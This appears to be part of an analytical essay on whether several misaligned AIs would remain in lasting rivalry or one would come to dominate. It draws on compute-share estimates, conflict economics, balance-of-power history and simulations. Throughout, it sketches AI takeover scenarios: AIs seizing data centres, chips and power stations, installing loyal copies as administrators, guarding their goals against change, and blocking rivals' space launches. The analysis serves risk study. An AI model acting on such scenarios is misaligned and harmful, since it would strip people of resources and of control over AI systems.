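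Computing power does seem to be concentrating in fewer companies. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry's annual investment would have to more than double each year from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

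There is less sign of one company pulling away from the other. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold, even though Anthropic started out smaller. Under strong increasing returns, the bigger company should have grown faster. Two companies are too few to settle whether an early lead already sustains itself, but their record is evidence against it.

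The best publicly available models were also close in capability in May 2026. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI put the top models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta within about four points of each other, with overlapping margins of error. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were eight points behind the leaders on average, or about four months. At that rate, the top models from the four companies were up to roughly two months apart.

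Trends in the gap depend on what researchers measure.

| Comparison | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general ability, May 2026 | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

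The first three figures come from the list of findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The rise from three to four months is small, and the cyber figure comes from different tests. According to Epoch AI, the American lead over China has varied between four and 14 months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months by the time the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026.

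Some of these estimates may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Companies also do not release some of their strongest models, so a lead may be growing that outsiders cannot measure.

On the available evidence, leads in ability have neither widened nor narrowed consistently, while computing power has become more concentrated in the top companies. If misaligned AIs emerged under these conditions, there would probably be several strong competitors at first.

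### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

If AI speeds up research most for whoever has the best AI, the leader could pull further ahead. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI expects this effect to become important within a few years and warns that it could widen gaps in ability even if gaps in computing power stayed the same.

Developers are producing more code. In July 2026, METR (2026) used an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output to estimate how much more productive the company's researchers had become. The productivity gain is smaller than eightfold because researchers also choose questions and interpret results. In the simplest version of METR's formula, the overall gain is 8^β, where β is coding's share of the work. If coding was a quarter of the work, researchers became 1.7 times as productive, and if it was half, 2.8 times. METR found that the estimate hardly depends on how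 easily extra code can make up for other kinds of work.

Surveys give figures in a similar range but are harder to trust. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the company's own staff survey was too small and too vague to show much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* likewise asked what question was behind a later claim of a fourfold gain.

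Progress in the models themselves has also accelerated, at least at Anthropic. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the company's Mythos Preview model scored about eight points higher than a model released two months earlier, a gain that used to take about six months. The pace of progress had risen 1.86-fold or 4.28-fold, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. One unusually good model could explain much of this increase, and the increase does not show that AI caused it.

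METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. This is probably the best single figure, but outsiders cannot fully check it. According to Globaia, METR's October 2026 assessment of the company was subjective, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Doubling the pace of progress would not be enough for one AI to outgrow rivals only two months behind. If its resources doubled every three months instead of every six, it would have only about 1.6 times the resources of its closest rival. To have ten times as much, it would need to double its resources every 18 days.

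## Do rivalries without a ruler last?

If no AI can outgrow its rivals quickly, several might end up armed and roughly equal, with no authority above them. States have been in this position for thousands of years. Some groups of states stayed divided for centuries, while others fell to one conqueror. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether winning one fight makes the winner strong enough to win the next.

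### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, uses "anarchy" for any situation in which contestants can seize resources and must defend their own, because nobody above them sets rules. His examples include gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, gold miners fighting claim jumpers in California, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly. Two gangs may treat the same street as their border for years because neither would gain by crossing it.

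In the model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. If F1 and F2 are the two sides' fighting efforts, their shares of the resources, p1 and p2, follow a contest success function:

p1 / p2 = (F1 / F2)^m

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. A side that puts twice as much effort into fighting as its rival gets 2^m times its rival's share, which is 59% of the total if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 89% if m is 3. Fortresses tend to lower m, while weapons that can destroy a whole army at once raise it.

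Whoever wins more resources can field more fighters next time. In the table, A starts with twice B's resources, and both always devote the same fraction of what they have to fighting.

| m | A's share after one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.8% | Practically 100% |

If m is below 1, A's lead shrinks and both sides survive, so anarchy can last. If m is above 1, the lead grows until A has nearly everything. The exponent m works much like φ in the growth of AIs, except that here the leader takes resources instead of building them.

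Anarchy also needs every side's income to stay above the minimum it needs to survive. More rivals make this harder, because they fight more and have less each. In the model, each of N equal rivals does best to spend a fraction

m(N − 1) / (N − m)

of its resources on fighting. Suppose m is 0.5 and there are 100 units of resources in total. Two rivals each spend a third on fighting and have 33 units left for production. Five each spend 44% and have 11 left. Six would have only nine each, so if an AI needs ten units to keep running, at most five can survive.

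When either condition fails, anarchy may become hierarchy, in which one side rules the others. It may also become what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, like fish in the open sea. This might happen with AIs if they could easily break into data centres but not keep them. Each AI would use the chips for a few hours and leave before a rival arrived, so none would have a reason to repair the power station.

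Low decisiveness would help weak parties too, including people. A side with a tenth of its opponent's fighting effort gets 24% of the resources if m is 0.5, but only 0.1% if m is 3. If low decisiveness let several AIs hold out against each other, people might also keep some resources, as long as their weapons worked against AIs at all.

In models of this kind, rivals that care more about the future are not reliably more peaceful. According to *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, longer time horizons can lead to open war instead of a settlement. This fits Powell's point that fighting once may use fewer resources than guarding against a rival forever.

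### Forty systems of states

Many political scientists have expected rivalries between states to be self-sustaining. In the best-known version of this theory, Kenneth Waltz argued that when one state grows too strong, others copy its methods and form alliances against it. If so, lasting domination should be nearly impossible in any period. Most of the evidence for the theory came from modern Europe.

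Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested the theory on other places and periods. They collected eight case studies:

- Assyria and its neighbours, 900–600 BC
- the Greek city-states and Persia
- the rise of Rome (two studies)
- ancient India
- ancient China
- the Americas, 1400–1800
- East Asia, 1300–1900

In these cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate the others. In a larger dataset covering more than 40 systems of states over 7,500 years, balanced and unbalanced periods were about equally common, according to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019).

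The eight cases refute the claim that a balance always returns, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because the researchers did not choose them at random. The larger set is a better guide and suggests roughly even odds. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), which summarises a review of four books, concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory. A weaker version, in which states often resist a leader but may fail to stop it, might still hold.

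A dominant state in these studies also has less control than a singleton would. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as hierarchical if one state has military and political control over most of it. The Roman system qualifies, although the Parthian Empire and the larger German tribes remained independent. An AI could dominate its rivals as Rome did and still be unable to prevent every threat to its rule.

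China came closer to permanent unity. Between 230 and 221 BC, the state of Qin conquered its last six rivals. But China later split again, and *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* takes two of its three examples of three-power rivalry from the third and sixth centuries AD in China. Oxford University Press' article therefore goes too far in claiming that the region never returned to a struggle between several states, though China did reunite after both periods.

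Over a much longer period, political units have tended to become fewer and larger. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes how large polities have risen and fallen over 12,000 years while many bands, tribes and chiefdoms merged into far fewer units. States have often consolidated whole regions, but none has ever ruled the whole world, as a singleton would.

### Why some leaders won and others didn't

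A coalition against a rising power benefits all its members, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to the others. Qi stayed out of the war while Qin defeated its other five rivals, then surrendered almost without a fight. The rising power can encourage this by offering a rival some of the spoils or bribing its officials. The states may also disagree about who the threat is. If two powers are rising, an alliance against one may help the other dominate.

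Such coalitions are rarer than the theory suggests. The political scientists Joseph Parent and Sebastian Rosato found almost no firm peacetime alliances of this kind among great powers in the last 200 years. No broad military alliance has formed against the United States since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. However, distance and nuclear weapons may make American power less frightening to other states than Qin's was to its neighbours.

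To overpower its rivals, a conqueror must also gain enough strength from the territory it takes. Suppose A has 100 units of strength and three rivals have 80 each, and A conquers one of them before the others react. If garrisons and rebellions use up most of what the new territory produces, A might gain only 20% of its value. A would then have 116 units against the remaining rivals' combined 160, so they could still contain it. If A gained 90%, it would have 172 units and could defeat both. Kaufman and colleagues therefore treat better administration as a major cause of empire.

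New powers can restore a balance. Russia and later the United States entered European politics from its edges and helped stop states at the centre from dominating it. An empire may even create its own opponents when tribes on its border organise into states to resist its pressure.

Distance also makes conquest harder, because armies weaken as they move away from home and orders take longer to arrive. But its effect depends on technology. The Aegean Sea seriously hindered Persia's expansion into Greece, while the Romans used the whole Mediterranean to move troops and goods. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography across their cases.

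These explanations help show why repeated attempts at lasting domination of Europe failed for about a thousand years. Coalitions and new entrants played a part, and people's attachment to their own countries made conquests harder to hold. Luck may also have mattered. If Napoleon had made peace before invading Russia, his domination might have lasted, and historians might now consider European unity inevitable.

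### Simulated states

Computer simulations can replay such a history many times under the same rules. In the 1990s the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman built a model in which small states share a grid. Each state draws resources from its territory and compares its strength with its neighbours'. A state with a large enough advantage may attack a neighbour and absorb some of its land. Some runs end with one empire and others with several great powers, even when only chance events differ.

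Cederman found that an advantage for defence can make a single winner more likely. If an attacker needs only slightly more strength than its target, many states expand at once, and several large ones may emerge that can check each other. If an attacker needs three times its target's strength, hardly any state can start expanding, but the first to do so can absorb its neighbours one after another while all the others are still small.

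Strong defences would therefore keep several AIs alive if no AI could ever overcome them, but might not if one AI could do so before the others. However, the simulated states follow simple rules and do not plan far ahead. Superhuman AIs might anticipate the first conqueror and unite against it before it had absorbed any of them.

### How AI would change the odds

The same influences would operate among AIs, but most of them would probably be weaker or stronger than they were among states.

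| Influence | Past empires | Rival AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Orders could take weeks to reach a province | Messages cross the Earth in under a second |
| Cost of control | Soldiers and officials used up much of what a conquest produced | Captured chips need electricity and guards, but no persuasion |
| Loyalty | Governors and generals could rebel | An AI could put copies of itself in charge |
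| Speed of conquest | Campaigns took months or years | A break-in might take hours or days |
| New entrants | Powers arrived from outside the region | Developers could train new AIs for as long as they had chips |

The most important difference from past rivalries between states could be that an AI can use loyal copies of itself as administrators. Conquest reduces the number of rivals, so systems of states stayed divided partly because empires broke up again when heirs fought over the throne or distant governors stopped obeying. An AI whose administrators all shared its goal would avoid most of these problems.

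Suppose a divided system has a 20% chance of uniting each century, and a united one has a 20% chance of breaking up. In the long run it would be united about half the time, roughly as in the historical record. If loyal copies cut the chance of a break-up to 1% per century and nothing else changed, it would be united about 95% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, but AI could make single rule far more common in this way without making conquest any easier.

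Copies might not stay loyal, though. If a copy ran a mining region for years, what it learned there could make its goals drift from the original's. The leader could prevent this by regularly replacing its administrators with fresh copies, but the new copies would lack local experience. It could also give them what the old copies had learned, if it knew how to do that without transferring the changed goals.

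Defenders could also make conquest less rewarding. An AI about to lose a data centre could destroy the chips, much as Samori burned crops ahead of the French. In the earlier example, A would then gain closer to 20% of its rival's strength than 90%. A fast enough attacker might seize the chips before the defender could react, so speed could make conquest both easier and more rewarding.

The last row of the table favours plurality, though perhaps only for a short time. While people or several AIs can still train new systems, a leader that defeats all its present rivals may soon face others, so it would have a strong reason to seize the chip factories. Once it had them, new powers could arrive only from space, because the contest would already cover the whole Earth.

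### Selection for expansion

Even if several AIs survived for a long time, their traits might change. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AIs could evolve by natural selection, as animals do. AIs differ from each other, they pass on their traits when someone copies or imitates them, and some spread more than others. After many generations, the AIs best at spreading would be the most common.

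*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and describes traits as "selfish" if they expand an AI's influence at people's expense. An AI can be selfish in this sense without meaning harm. For example, it might help engineers build a more intelligent successor that people understand less well. If companies prefer the more intelligent system, the trait spreads.

Selection of this kind could be slow. Suppose one AI puts everything into expansion and grows by 10% a month, while another devotes a twentieth of its effort to helping people and grows by 9.5%. If they start at the same size, the first takes about 42 years to become ten times as large as the second. At growth rates of 100% and 95% a month, it takes less than eight years. Small differences in growth would therefore hardly matter in a contest lasting weeks, but they could determine what survives a long peace.

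In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Developers choose which AIs to copy and can select for obedience, so even ruthless market competition need not favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. Misaligned AIs that had already seized chips would be in that position, so the reply is much more reassuring about the years before a contest than about a rivalry after it.

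Superhuman AIs could resist selection in another way. An AI that cared about its present goal would not want successors with a different one, and it could check every copy for changes. It could also expand as fast as possible first and pursue its goal later. For a long time, a paperclip maximiser that did this would be hard to tell apart from a pencil maximiser, and neither would need to change its goal to keep up. Selection might then remove AIs that insisted on protecting people immediately, but leave the rest with many different final goals.

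### Arguments for an early end

The period after superhuman AIs appear could be too unstable to last. If the lead keeps changing, several AIs may in turn gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the rivalry lasts only if none of them uses it. If five successive leaders each had a 30% chance of using their advantage, the chance that at least one would do so is 83%.

A small group of survivors might not be stable either. According to *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, when one of three great powers suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to take what it has. Among three AIs, a serious software failure in one of them might start such a race. The other two could divide what they took and stay roughly equal, but if one got most of it, it might be strong enough to defeat the other.

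The AIs could also end their rivalry peacefully by merging. Since fighting and merging can both lead to a single ruler, the rivalry lasts only if neither does.

### Arguments for lasting plurality

The main reason to think that rivalry could last anyway is that rivals can form coalitions against a leader. In empire-building computer games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually keeps growing until nobody can stop him. In games between people, the other players often combine against whoever is getting ahead, and long games tend to settle into two large alliances of nearly equal strength.

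Rival AIs could be more like these players than like ancient kings. They would understand the danger of a runaway leader, and they could negotiate within seconds. Qi's rulers might have joined the other states against Qin if they had seen clearly that Qin would conquer them after the others. But game players lose nothing real when an ally betrays them, and the rules stop anyone from winning in a single move. A coalition of AIs would be little use against a leader that could disable every member of the coalition on the first day. It would be most useful if growth slowed before any AI got that far ahead.

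Settling other star systems could make a rivalry last much longer. An AI in another star system would be very hard to remove, because an attacker would need years to reach even the nearest star, and the defenders might see it coming and have a whole star's energy to use against it. Suppose the chance that one AI comes to rule the rest is 20% in the first century and halves every century after that, as the AIs move out of each other's reach. The chance that no AI ever rules the rest would then be about 65%. If the risk instead stayed at 20% per century, as it might on a single planet, the chance that the AIs would still have no ruler after 1,000 years would be only 11%.

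To benefit from this, the AIs would first have to leave the solar system. An AI that controlled most of the energy collected around the Sun might be able to stop the others from launching anything, even if it could not destroy them. It would then get nearly everything outside the solar system, though its rivals would survive. But it would have to block launches for a very long time, and a single successful launch could be enough for a rival to settle outside the solar system.

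The case for an early end to rivalry looks somewhat stronger for AIs confined to Earth, because loyal copies would remove one of the main causes of division and new powers could come from few places. A rivalry could still easily outlast people's chance to benefit from it. If AIs took the power stations in the first two months and then remained divided for 50 years, the rivalry would be short by historical standards, but people would have spent nearly all of it without electricity.
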